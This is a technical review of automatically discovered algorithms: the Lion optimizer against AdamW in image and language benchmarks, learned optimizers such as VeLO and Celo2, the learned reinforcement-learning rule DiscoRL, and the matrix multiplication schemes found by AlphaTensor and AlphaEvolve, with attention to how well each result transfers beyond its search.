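The table shows ImageNet accuracy, averaged over three runs. ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 are Vision Transformers with 22 and 87 million parameters. CoAtNet-3 combines attention with convolutions, and ResNet-50 uses convolutions only. Strong augmentation here means RandAugment plus a method that blends pairs of images.

| Network | Strong augmentation | AdamW | Lion | Gain |
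|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.34 | 76.45 | 0.11 |
| ViT-S/16 | No | 76.12 | 76.70 | 0.58 |
| ViT-S/16 | Yes | 78.89 | 79.46 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 75.48 | 77.44 | 1.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 80.12 | 80.77 | 0.65 |
| CoAtNet-3 | Yes | 84.45 | 84.87 | 0.42 |

Lion's largest gain over AdamW was on ViT-B/16 trained without strong augmentation. Its training loss there was higher than AdamW's (0.75 against 0.61), but it did better on new images. Lion seems to have reduced memorisation, as augmentation is meant to, which would explain why augmentation cut the gain by two thirds. But augmentation didn't change the gain on ViT-S/16, so this can't be the whole explanation.

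The Vision Transformer comparisons used batches of 4,096 images, which also favoured Lion. When the team varied the batch size for ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation, Lion did best at 4,096 but AdamW did best at 256. Some of the 0.65-point gain may therefore disappear if each optimizer uses its own best batch size. A lab that needs large batches to keep many chips busy would still benefit from Lion.

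Lion's results on larger image tasks were good but uneven. A Vision Transformer pre-trained with Lion on a Google collection of 300 million images matched one twice its size trained with AdamW, and used a third of the computation. An image generator trained with Lion at 256×256 pixels reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. In a text-to-image model, Lion showed no clear improvement at the first, low-resolution stage.

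Lion's advantage in language modeling disappeared in the largest tests. A 731-million-parameter model trained on books reached the same loss twice as fast with Lion as with AdamW. Chen and colleagues then trained models of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, and found no difference in perplexity at any point in training between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. The Lion models scored slightly higher on language tasks, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on generation and 0.4 to 0.7 on understanding, but the team considers perplexity the more reliable measure.

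Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less with very large, high-quality datasets. The smaller language experiments fit this idea. Each processed about 33 billion tokens, and on one of the two datasets the largest model overfitted severely, which suggests many passes over the same text. If Lion helps mainly by limiting memorisation, it would do little for a model that sees each text only once.

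### PowerSign and AddSign

An earlier search at Google had produced two optimizers, PowerSign and AddSign, in 2017. Both enlarge the step when the gradient and the momentum have the same sign and shrink it when they disagree. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of each and trained the same two Vision Transformers with strong augmentation:

| Optimizer | Origin | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 |
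|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSign | Search, 2017 | 77.36 | 78.95 |
| AddSign | Search, 2017 | 77.37 | 78.50 |
| AdamW | People | 78.89 | 80.12 |
| Lion | Search, 2023 | 79.46 | 80.77 |

PowerSign and AddSign both lost to AdamW by more than a point. The 2017 search that found them could combine the gradient and momentum in new ways but could not change how momentum was computed, and Lion's useful novelty is in that computation. Their steps also grow in proportion to the gradient, unlike Lion's. That probably hurts in Transformers, where gradient sizes vary widely between weights.

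### Independent tests on language models

Three independent groups have since compared Lion with AdamW for pre-training language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested 11 optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change did. They repeated this at several model sizes and for training runs of one to eight times the "Chinchilla" length, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter.

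To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss $\hat L$ as a function of the number of training tokens $D$. They then found how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss:

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{other}}} \quad\text{where}\quad \hat L(D_{\text{AdamW}}) = L_{\text{other}}$$

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), at the Swiss university EPFL, trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and varied the batch size more widely. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, trained the largest models for *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, which compares three optimizers.

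| Benchmark | Model size | Tokens per batch | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130M to 520M | 0.4M or more | At most 5% slower, sometimes slightly faster |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124M | 16,000 | Worse |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124M | 262,000 | As good or better |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720M | 1M | Worse |
| Schlotthauer and colleagues | 2.7B | 4M | Faster to train, less accurate on language tasks |

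None of these results comes close to the twofold speedup on books. Wen and colleagues also found that Lion fell further behind AdamW as models grew, and Semenov and colleagues write that it scaled poorly to 720 million parameters. In the Fraunhofer runs, Lion's loss fell fastest at first, but AdamW had overtaken it by the end of a single pass through 60 billion tokens, so stopping early would have favored the wrong optimizer for the full run.

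Schlotthauer and colleagues also trained models on five passes through 12 billion tokens, which roughly tests whether Lion helps mainly with repeated data. AdamW still gave the best accuracy on language tasks for both network designs they tried. But five passes may be too few for memorisation to do much harm, and the team could do only one run per setting.

Lion's memory savings are easier to rely on. Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. According to *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers (Ranganath, 2026), storing one number per weight takes about 4 gigabytes per billion parameters at standard precision. The saving follows from the update rule, so it doesn't depend on the dataset or model size. Chen and colleagues needed at least 16 chips to train ViT-B/16 with AdamW but only 8 with Lion.

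"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", which introduced Lion, reports that it ran 2 to 15% more training steps per second than AdamW or Adafactor. Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by token count and ignore differences in time per step. A Lion run that needs 5% more tokens could therefore finish at about the same time as an AdamW run. In tests at EPFL, however, Lion's speed advantage was small.

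### Why tuning changes the result

Each step multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ before the gradient update, so the strength of weight decay depends on the product of the learning rate $\eta$ and the decay coefficient $\lambda$. Lion needs a smaller $\eta$ than AdamW, and therefore a larger $\lambda$ to keep the same decay strength. For ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation, Chen and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$ with AdamW, and $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 10$ with Lion, which gives a product of 0.001 in both cases.

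The search itself raised the weight decay $\lambda$ from AdamW's 0.01 to 0.46 and lowered the constant that sets the learning rate from 0.001 to about 0.0002. Years later, Wen and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ in their language models was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing the two optimizers at the usual 0.1 is therefore unfair to Lion, because that is about the best value for AdamW but only a sixth of the best value for Lion.

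Poor settings can hurt AdamW just as much. Many papers on new optimizers used the training recipe of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for their baseline. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed speedups of about two times for many of the new optimizers, so a weak baseline could account for the entire claimed speedup.

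Lion may also be harder to tune than AdamW. In the EPFL tests, it diverged at a learning rate of 0.002, the rate at which some other optimizers did best. Its best learning rate fell by half when the model grew from 124 to 210 million parameters, while AdamW's stayed the same. Schlotthauer and colleagues also found Lion sensitive to the learning rate. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that Lion tolerated a wider range of settings than AdamW on ViT-B/16.

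Most training runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Many comparisons simply copy the warmup length, but it can change how Lion ranks against AdamW. At 124 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues found that Lion beat the AdamW baseline once they lengthened the warmup from 2,000 steps to 8,000 or 32,000.

### Does batch size explain the disagreements?

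Batch size explains part of the difference for Lion. When Semenov and colleagues increased the batch size for a model with 124 million parameters, keeping total tokens fixed, Lion went from trailing AdamW to matching or slightly beating it. This matches the image results, where Lion's lead over AdamW grew to 2.5 points with batches of about 32,000 images. It also fits Lion's sign-based update rule, since larger batches give less noisy gradients, which have the right sign more often.

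Lion still lost at 720 million parameters, where the batches were even larger. Larger batches meant fewer steps for the same amount of text, so model size was not the only thing that changed. Lion also lost ground as models grew in the Stanford benchmark, which used different methods and tuned the batch size. Neither benchmark tested Lion beyond 720 million parameters.

The two groups disagree more sharply about which optimizer is best. At Stanford, Muon, Soap and Kron, which treat each weight matrix as a whole, performed best. At EPFL, AdEMAMix and MARS, which refine AdamW's running averages, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. The most carefully tuned EPFL runs used batches of about 0.1 million tokens or fewer, where averaging away noise helps most, while the Stanford runs used at least 0.4 million.

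That can't explain the EPFL results at 720 million parameters, where the batch was a million tokens. Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. The EPFL team carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while the Stanford team usually found 0.004 to 0.008 best at a similar size. Running both sets of settings in the same code would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this yet.

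### Human-designed optimizers shrank too

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best known of the recent human designs. It does to a whole matrix roughly what Lion does to single numbers. Any matrix $M$ of momentum values can be written as

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ describe a set of perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces all the strengths with 1 and updates the weights with approximately $UV^\top$. Lion gives every entry of the matrix the same size of step, while Muon does so for every direction. It computes this with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs and TPUs do quickly.

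Muon and the other matrix-based optimizers trained Wen and colleagues' 130-million-parameter models up to 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW did, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. NAdamW, a small and much older modification of AdamW, did about as well at that larger size. On ten language tasks, the Muon model averaged 66.98% and the AdamW model 67.15%, so Muon's remaining advantage in loss did not visibly improve task performance.

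A speedup of 1.1 is also close to the extra computation per step, which good implementations keep below 10%. At 10%, it would cancel the saving in tokens. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs with much smaller models and predicted that at 7 billion parameters Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

Wen and colleagues describe Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, trained with a variant of Muon, as the notable exception to the slow adoption of new optimizers in large training runs. Ranganath still describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for most language-model training. Chen and colleagues report that Google uses Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search ads, which is Lion's best-documented production use.

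### Optimizers found by agents in 2026

Newer searches start from Muon. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent proposes a hypothesis, another writes candidate optimizers, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth reviews the results. The agents write in a small language made for optimizers, and a compiler rejects faulty programs before any training. If the search stalls, the agents can add simple operations to the language.

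Their best find, RS-MR, makes three additions to Muon. It rescales the rows of the momentum matrix before Muon's operation, damps the result, and weakens the update in blocks of the matrix where it disagrees with the gradient. RS-MR needs only 0.4% more optimizer memory than Muon. The largest test was a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained on 3.15 billion tokens:

| Optimizer | Validation bits per byte |
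|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.798 |
| Muon | 0.803 |
| AdamW | 0.898 |
| Lion | 0.920 |

The gap between Muon and AdamW is suspiciously wide, at more than 10% of the loss. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimated that a 1% difference in loss is equivalent to 20 to 25% of training. That would make Muon several times as fast as AdamW, but no speedup in the Stanford benchmark exceeded 1.4 times. Li and colleagues gave all 16 optimizers the same model, data, batch size and number of steps, but their protocol doesn't mention tuning each one separately. Poor settings for AdamW and Lion are a likely explanation for the gap, so the table is weak evidence about Lion.

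RS-MR's lead over Muon is only 0.6%. It was ahead at all 12 checkpoints, but these came from the same pair of runs, so they are not independent confirmations. The team also chose RS-MR partly for its results in long runs of this kind, so the lead may partly reflect selection bias. Repeating the comparison with new seeds and separate tuning would take far less compute than the search.

The run was also short. The model has 546 million parameters outside its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, so it was trained on about six tokens per parameter. The shortest runs in the Stanford benchmark used 20. In that benchmark, Muon was the best optimizer in short runs but lost to Soap and Kron in longer ones, so a small lead at six tokens per parameter could easily reverse with more training. Li and colleagues call for tests with larger models, longer training and other datasets before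 anyone draws general conclusions.

Better instructions to the agents could reduce some of these weaknesses. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that instructs an agent to change one variable per experiment and to move from quick checks to full benchmarks, while a researcher reviews its reports. Changing one variable at a time would help separate the effects of RS-MR's three additions. Moving to full benchmarks would catch a lead that fades in longer runs, provided the benchmarks are long enough and AdamW and Muon are retuned for them.

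## Do discoveries generalise further when the search covers more varied tasks?

Searching on more varied tasks seems to make discoveries more general, but mainly in the respects that the search varied. The best evidence comes from update rules that are neural networks with many adjustable numbers, rather than three-line formulas like Lion's. Google trained one such rule, VeLO, on an enormous range of small tasks. It worked on several kinds of network outside that range but failed on much larger models and longer runs. A later rule, Celo2, worked on larger models than VeLO did after a search on only four tiny tasks, because its designers had the learned network control much less of the update.

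### How an outer loop trains an update rule

Training such a rule takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rule trains an ordinary model. If the model has weights $\phi$ and gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, and the rule $U$ has its own adjustable numbers $\theta$, each step is

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U(g_t,\dots;\theta)$$

After $N$ steps, the outer loop scores the rule by how well the model turned out, for example by its final loss $L(\theta) = \ell_N(\phi_N)$. It then adjusts $\theta$ to try to improve this score and starts again with a new model. After the outer loop finishes, $\theta$ stays fixed and people can use the rule much as they use AdamW.

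One way to find the right adjustment is to try small random changes to the rule, an approach called evolution strategies:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random change drawn from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets its size. The outer loop trains a model with each altered copy of the rule, then moves $\theta$ away from the changes that led to high losses. It needs only the final losses, so it doesn't have to compute gradients through thousands of training steps.

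A rule with a single adjustable number shows why the choice of inner tasks matters. Suppose the loss is $h\phi^2/2$, where $h$ is its steepness, and the rule is $U = \alpha g$. Each step then multiplies $\phi$ by $1-\alpha h$. A search on $h=1$ alone picks $\alpha = 1$, which reaches the minimum in one step, but at $h=3$ the same rule doubles the error every time. A search that covers both values and minimises the slower of the two picks $\alpha = 0.5$, which halves the error at either steepness. This rule converges only for $h$ below 4, slightly beyond the range of the search. A rule that divided the gradient by $h$ would work at any steepness, even after a search on one value. Real networks have no single $h$ to divide by, but learned optimizers use both wider searches and built-in rescaling.

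### VeLO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) took the first approach to an extreme. Its optimizer has two levels. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network takes in summary statistics, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed. It produces the settings of a tiny second network, with two layers of four units, which computes the update for each weight. The user specifies the planned number of steps but no learning rate.

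The outer loop drew its inner tasks at random, varying the dataset, loss function, width, depth, activation function and model family. The model families ranged from simple image networks to Transformers and other learned optimizers. The outer loop also altered the tasks, for instance by changing the numerical precision. To save computation, it drew quick tasks more often than slow ones. The search still took about 4,000 TPU-months, about 40 times the chip time of the Lion search.

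The team first tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to finish within an hour on one chip. It beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and was more than four times as fast on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat NAdamW with the best of 1,000 settings. These tasks resembled those in the search, which had included no object detectors, networks that reconstruct 3D scenes, or MLP-Mixers, an image architecture without attention or convolutions. Results on those three model types are therefore better evidence of transfer. VeLO did better than the standard optimizer on an object detector, and it matched or beat tuned optimizers at reducing the training loss of the other two types.

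Metz and colleagues are frank about where VeLO fails:

- **Model size.** It fell behind tuned baselines above roughly 500 million parameters. Only a few search tasks were even 5% of that size. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained unstably and did worse than with untuned Adafactor.
- **Training length.** The search used runs of up to 20,000 steps, then some of up to 200,000. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the baseline in 184,000. But from 200,000 steps on, VeLO's results got worse in absolute terms as well as relative to the baseline.
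- **Starting point.** Every inner run began from random weights. When VeLO took over a partly trained model, the loss often jumped immediately.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The search included none. VeLO taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk with one method, though less well than Adam did, and with another method the robot only learned to stand still.

### An independent check of VeLO

A year later, in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five human-designed optimizers on four larger workloads: image classification, MRI reconstruction, ad-click prediction and molecule classification. They set a target for each workload and measured which optimizers reached it within a time limit.

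VeLO's only user input, the planned number of steps, needed tuning. When Rezk and colleagues gave VeLO the full number of steps that fitted into the time limit, it reached the training target for molecules but not for ad clicks. With 75% of that number, it reached the target for ad clicks but not for molecules. Adam reached all four training targets with its default settings, so VeLO was clearly not the faster optimizer on the measure its search had used to select it. VeLO's inventors had reported that it matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six similar workloads. Rezk and colleagues suspect that their own Adam had a better learning-rate schedule.

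VeLO did better on validation data than the paper's conclusions suggest. It reached three of the four validation targets, while NAdamW reached two and Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues point out that several of these workloads overfit, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on validation. The baselines were also untuned. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% accuracy and default NAdamW reached 71.4%, but a tuned baseline reached 77.5%.

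### Fewer tasks, better transfer

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained their optimizer on four tasks, in which small networks classified images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The search took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's search took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

Celo2 trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a million times larger than its search tasks, and ended with a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. It also trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in its search. There it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's search had included Vision Transformers and ImageNet. On Atari games, where VeLO stalled at low scores, Celo2 did about as well as tuned AdamW.

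The likely reason is that Celo2's network has fewer decisions to make. VeLO's network sets the size of every step and works out its own schedule over the run. Celo2 leaves the learning rate to the user, who combines it with a standard schedule. It also rescales the network's output $\Delta$ for each weight matrix to a fixed average size:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(\Delta^2)}}$$

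The network therefore decides only how the update is distributed within the matrix. The full version also applies Muon's matrix operation to the output and uses AdamW for biases and other one-dimensional parameters. The parts that people designed contain most of what has to change when the model or the run gets larger.

Moudgil and colleagues tested these choices on a 30-million-parameter language model, using a simpler version without Muon's operation or AdamW:

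| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.812 |
| No rescaling of the output | 3.961 |
| Rescaling added only after the search | 3.992 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation multiplies the inner network's weights by random factors during the search, which changes the gradients. Leaving it out hurt results four times as much as leaving out the rescaling. So variety mattered in this search too, although it was artificial and took little compute to produce. The scale of weights and gradients is one difference between small and large networks, and varying it directly may have provided much of the benefit that VeLO's search got from thousands of real tasks.

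The lead over AdamW is less certain than the stability, because AdamW may have been poorly tuned. The team tried seven learning rates for both optimizers, none above 0.001, which is well below the rates that usually worked best in the Stanford benchmark. VeLO ran untuned, as its designers intended.

A comparison with Muon isolates the learned network's contribution much better. On a 124-million-parameter model, one version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in applying the matrix operation to the learned network's output instead of to the momentum. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, a difference too small to separate from noise. Much of the full version's performance on language models may therefore come from Muon's design. Celo2 also stores about twice as many extra numbers per weight as Adam.

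Other learned optimizers from 2026 also come close to human designs without clearly beating them. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) again uses four small image tasks, but lets the learned rule imitate AdamW or Muon during the search. These optimizers transferred to models with hundreds of millions of parameters and improved on Celo2, though Muon still had the lowest validation loss. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), a search of 0.87 GPU-hours on 160-step training runs produced a rule that matched Adam on the language model BERT-Base. The rule updated 85 million of the model's parameters, about 10,000 times as many as in its largest search task, but Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer.

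### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. The update rule determines how that experience changes the agent. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature in 2025, presented a learned update rule called DiscoRL. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain how it works.

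The agent's network produces probabilities for its possible actions, along with extra predictions that have no preset meaning. The DiscoRL rule is a second network that takes in these outputs and the rewards, and produces targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. These targets define the loss that the agent minimises by adjusting its weights. To improve the rule, the system trains a large population of agents that share one copy of it, each in its own environment, and uses calculus to work out how a change in the rule would have improved their performance. The rule started out random, and by the end of the search the extra predictions carried information about large rewards ahead and about how varied the agent's future actions would be.

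The team discovered Disco57 using 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections that the search had not used, ProcGen and the three-dimensional DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested the two versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of results, which was higher than any earlier human-designed rule. But the search had used those same games, so the score is not evidence of transfer.

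The rule also did well in the unfamiliar games, which had different kinds of images and actions, and in agents much larger than those in the search, which is evidence that it transfers. According to Oh and colleagues, performance improved with the number, variety and complexity of the search environments and with the total amount of experience. This is the most direct support for the idea that breadth helps. However, the step from Disco57 to Disco103 added both more environments and new kinds of environment, so we can't tell which change mattered. A narrow search can also produce some transfer. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used only toy environments to find an earlier rule, which learned to play Atari games to some extent.

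### Outside tests of Disco103

Two later studies tested Disco103 in settings its search had not covered. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared it with three standard human-designed methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, on small, controlled tasks. In Catch, a simple game, Disco103 kept at least 80% of the best possible score when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. At a factor of 1,000, A2C scored almost nothing. The search may have made Disco103 robust to reward scale, because Atari games give out points on very different scales. People had also built in a function that compresses large values, which may have helped.

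The other results were mixed. In a version of Catch that never ends, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but in another endless task DQN led by 0.96 to 0.73. In a test of exploration with rare rewards, Disco103 reached a final success rate of 52% and A2C reached 89%. When the controls were reversed partway through training, DQN did slightly better than Disco103 if both stored the same amount of past experience. Disco103 had seemed to adapt much better when the amounts differed.

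*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) paired a Disco103 agent with a partner that was learning at the same time, a condition absent from every environment used in the search. In a short navigation run, the team's score rose by 1.07, but with its original, untrained partner the trained Disco103 agent scored 0.12 lower than at the start. Nearly all the progress had come from the partner or from habits specific to that pair. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, with both its own partner and unfamiliar ones. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with its training partner, but with unfamiliar partners it scored 3.0 and Disco103 scored 10.0.

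### Do failures follow the gaps in the search?

| Rule | Varied in the search | Absent or barely varied | Beyond the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Model family, dataset, loss function, width, depth | Models above 25M parameters, runs above 200,000 steps, trained starting weights, reinforcement learning | New model families mostly worked; all four gaps caused failures |
| Celo2 | Image dataset, weight scale, runs of up to 2,000 steps | Model type, model size, kind of data | Worked on language, large images and Atari, with a tuned learning rate |
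| Disco103 | Games, images, actions, goals | Learning partners, tasks without an end | Mixed, with no general collapse |

VeLO's failures closely match the gaps in its search. This is partly because Metz and colleagues looked for failures far from the search tasks, but the failures related to model size and training length appeared gradually as the test tasks got further from those in the search. In an independent check, however, VeLO missed the training target for a ResNet on full-size ImageNet, although its search had included both ResNets and a version of ImageNet with tiny images. Including a model family and a dataset in the search therefore did not guarantee success at a larger scale.

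A gap in the search doesn't always lead to failure. Celo2's search had gaps almost everywhere, but Celo2 still worked because rescaling and a user-chosen learning rate meant that much less had to transfer. Quantities that can grow without limit, such as model size and run length, seem to need the most care. A search can cover only part of their range, so a rule that depends on them has to extrapolate.

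Varying the right quantity also helps little if candidates can raise their scores in the wrong way. AlphaEvolve's activation functions did this by using batch statistics to handle out-of-range inputs.

VeLO and Celo2 differ in architecture, tuning and search compute as well as in their tasks, so these comparisons don't measure how much task variety helps in general. Training Celo2's network on VeLO's tasks, with the same compute as a search on the original four tasks, would isolate the effect.

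### Do short formulas transfer better than learned networks?

Chen and colleagues, who found Lion, argued that formulas should generalise better than learned rules. A short formula has few constants, so it has little room to store peculiarities of the search tasks, whereas a learned rule can have 200,000 adjustable numbers. People can also read a formula and remove the parts that look accidental, as they did with Lion.

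But brevity isn't enough to make a discovery generalise, since PowerSign, AddSign and most of the activation functions from the 2017 search were also short and did not. Comparing Lion with VeLO can't show whether more varied search tasks help, because the two searches had almost nothing in common.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two forms more directly in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They took learned networks that replace parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm and used evolutionary search to find formulas that imitate them. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write formulas for the same job and improve them using their scores. They then tested the networks and both sets of formulas in environments outside the search.

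| Learned part | Formula imitating the network | Formula by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large policy changes | About as good as the network | Best in new environments, worst in the search environments |
| Simple optimizer, 8 inputs | Poor, with numerical breakdowns in one case | Best in both |
| Optimizer with about 20 inputs | Failed | Failed |
| The same optimizer with memory | Not attempted | Better than the network in new environments |

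Turning a network into a formula rarely improved transfer, which suggests that a formula's shortness does not itself help. Copying a network into another network of the same size worked at least as well, and sometimes improved transfer slightly, perhaps because imitation smooths out some of the original's quirks.

The language model's formulas often transferred best, but they had two other advantages. The model started from PPO or a standard optimizer and usually stayed close to it, so its formulas built on a widely tested design. Goldie and colleagues also tuned the learning rate of its optimizers for each environment, while the learned networks had no such setting. Celo2 had a similar advantage over VeLO. Current language models may not share the failure with 20 inputs, since they are much stronger than o3-mini. The team trained each rule only once, so the smaller differences in the table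 could be due to chance.

A learned network can also help people find a formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* began with a network that learned the penalty in the first row of the table. The researchers studied what the network had learned and used it to write a new formula, which reached state-of-the-art performance on simulated robots.

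## How far do the algorithms found by AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve reach?

The matrix multiplication methods that AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found are proven correct for every matrix whose entries belong to the number systems the proof covers. Whether they save time depends on the size of the matrices and on the machine, and for AlphaEvolve's best-known result the saving is small. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch have also produced heuristics, which are decision rules that tend to work well but have no proof covering every input. The evidence for these heuristics comes from tests and covers little beyond the inputs tested.

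### Checking a scheme exactly

Strassen's method for 2×2 matrices is small enough to check by hand. The top-right entry of the product should be $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$. Strassen forms seven products, each a sum of entries of the first matrix times a sum of entries of the second, and builds the answer by adding and subtracting them. Two of the seven give the top-right entry:

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$$

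The unwanted $a_{11}b_{22}$ cancels, and similar cancellations give the other three entries.

The general check works the same way. In a scheme with $R$ multiplications, let $u_t(i,j)$ be the coefficient of $a_{ij}$ in the first factor of product $t$, and $v_t(k,l)$ the coefficient of $b_{kl}$ in the second. Let $w_t(m,n)$ be the amount of product $t$ that goes into entry $(m,n)$ of the answer. The scheme is correct exactly when

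$$\sum_{t=1}^{R} u_t(i,j)\,v_t(k,l)\,w_t(m,n) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=m,\ j=k,\ l=n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for every choice of the six indices. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, use these conditions under their usual name, the Brent equations. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of them, which a computer can check almost instantly. They involve only the coefficients of the scheme and none of the entries being multiplied, so a finite check settles the matter for infinitely many matrices.

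It therefore makes no difference how a search found the coefficients. AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, treated the search as a game. The player starts with the array that represents matrix multiplication, subtracts one simple piece per move and tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible. AlphaEvolve instead evolved a program that looks for the pieces by gradient descent. Novikov and colleagues scored each program on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and on how often it reached that number from different random starts. For 14 matrix formats, the resulting schemes use fewer multiplications than the best previously known schemes.

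### From 4×4 to 1,024×1,024

A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be cut into a 4×4 grid of 256×256 blocks. Blocks can be added, scaled and multiplied much like numbers, so the 4×4 scheme applies to them too. It turns one large multiplication into 48 multiplications of 256×256 blocks, and the same scheme applies to each of those. After five rounds, only single numbers are left.

Blocks differ from numbers in one important way, which is that $AB$ and $BA$ are usually different. The scheme above always keeps entries of the first matrix on the left, so this does no harm. Other shortcuts do depend on the order. One of them rewrites a sum of two products as

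$$x_1y_1+x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

and saves work because $x_1x_2$ and $y_1y_2$ can be reused for other entries. With blocks the right-hand side produces $y_2x_2$ where the answer needs $x_2y_2$. Novikov and colleagues point out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices already existed, but that nobody can apply them recursively to larger ones.

With $R$ multiplications at 4×4, full recursion on an $n\times n$ matrix takes $n^{\log_4 R}$ multiplications:

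| Method | 4×4 | 1,024×1,024 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 1,074 million | 3 |
| Strassen | 49 | 282 million | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 255 million | 2.792 |

One round saves about 2% over Strassen, and five rounds save 9.8%. Each further fourfold increase in size adds roughly another 2%. Theorists have gone much further. Moran and colleagues give the current record exponent as about 2.371, but the methods behind such records have such large overheads that they would be faster only for astronomically large matrices.

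### Which numbers does each scheme cover?

| Scheme | Multiplications | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | Any numbers |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any numbers that can be halved |

AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm has the lowest count in the table, but it works only in the arithmetic of single bits and its extensions. In that arithmetic, 3 equals 1 and 2 equals 0, so the algorithm's coefficients can satisfy the Brent equations even though they give wrong answers with ordinary numbers.

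AlphaEvolve's scheme works for real matrices, since real numbers are also complex. But its intermediate sums contain $\sqrt{-1}$, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. For real matrices, this would add far more multiplications than the scheme saves.

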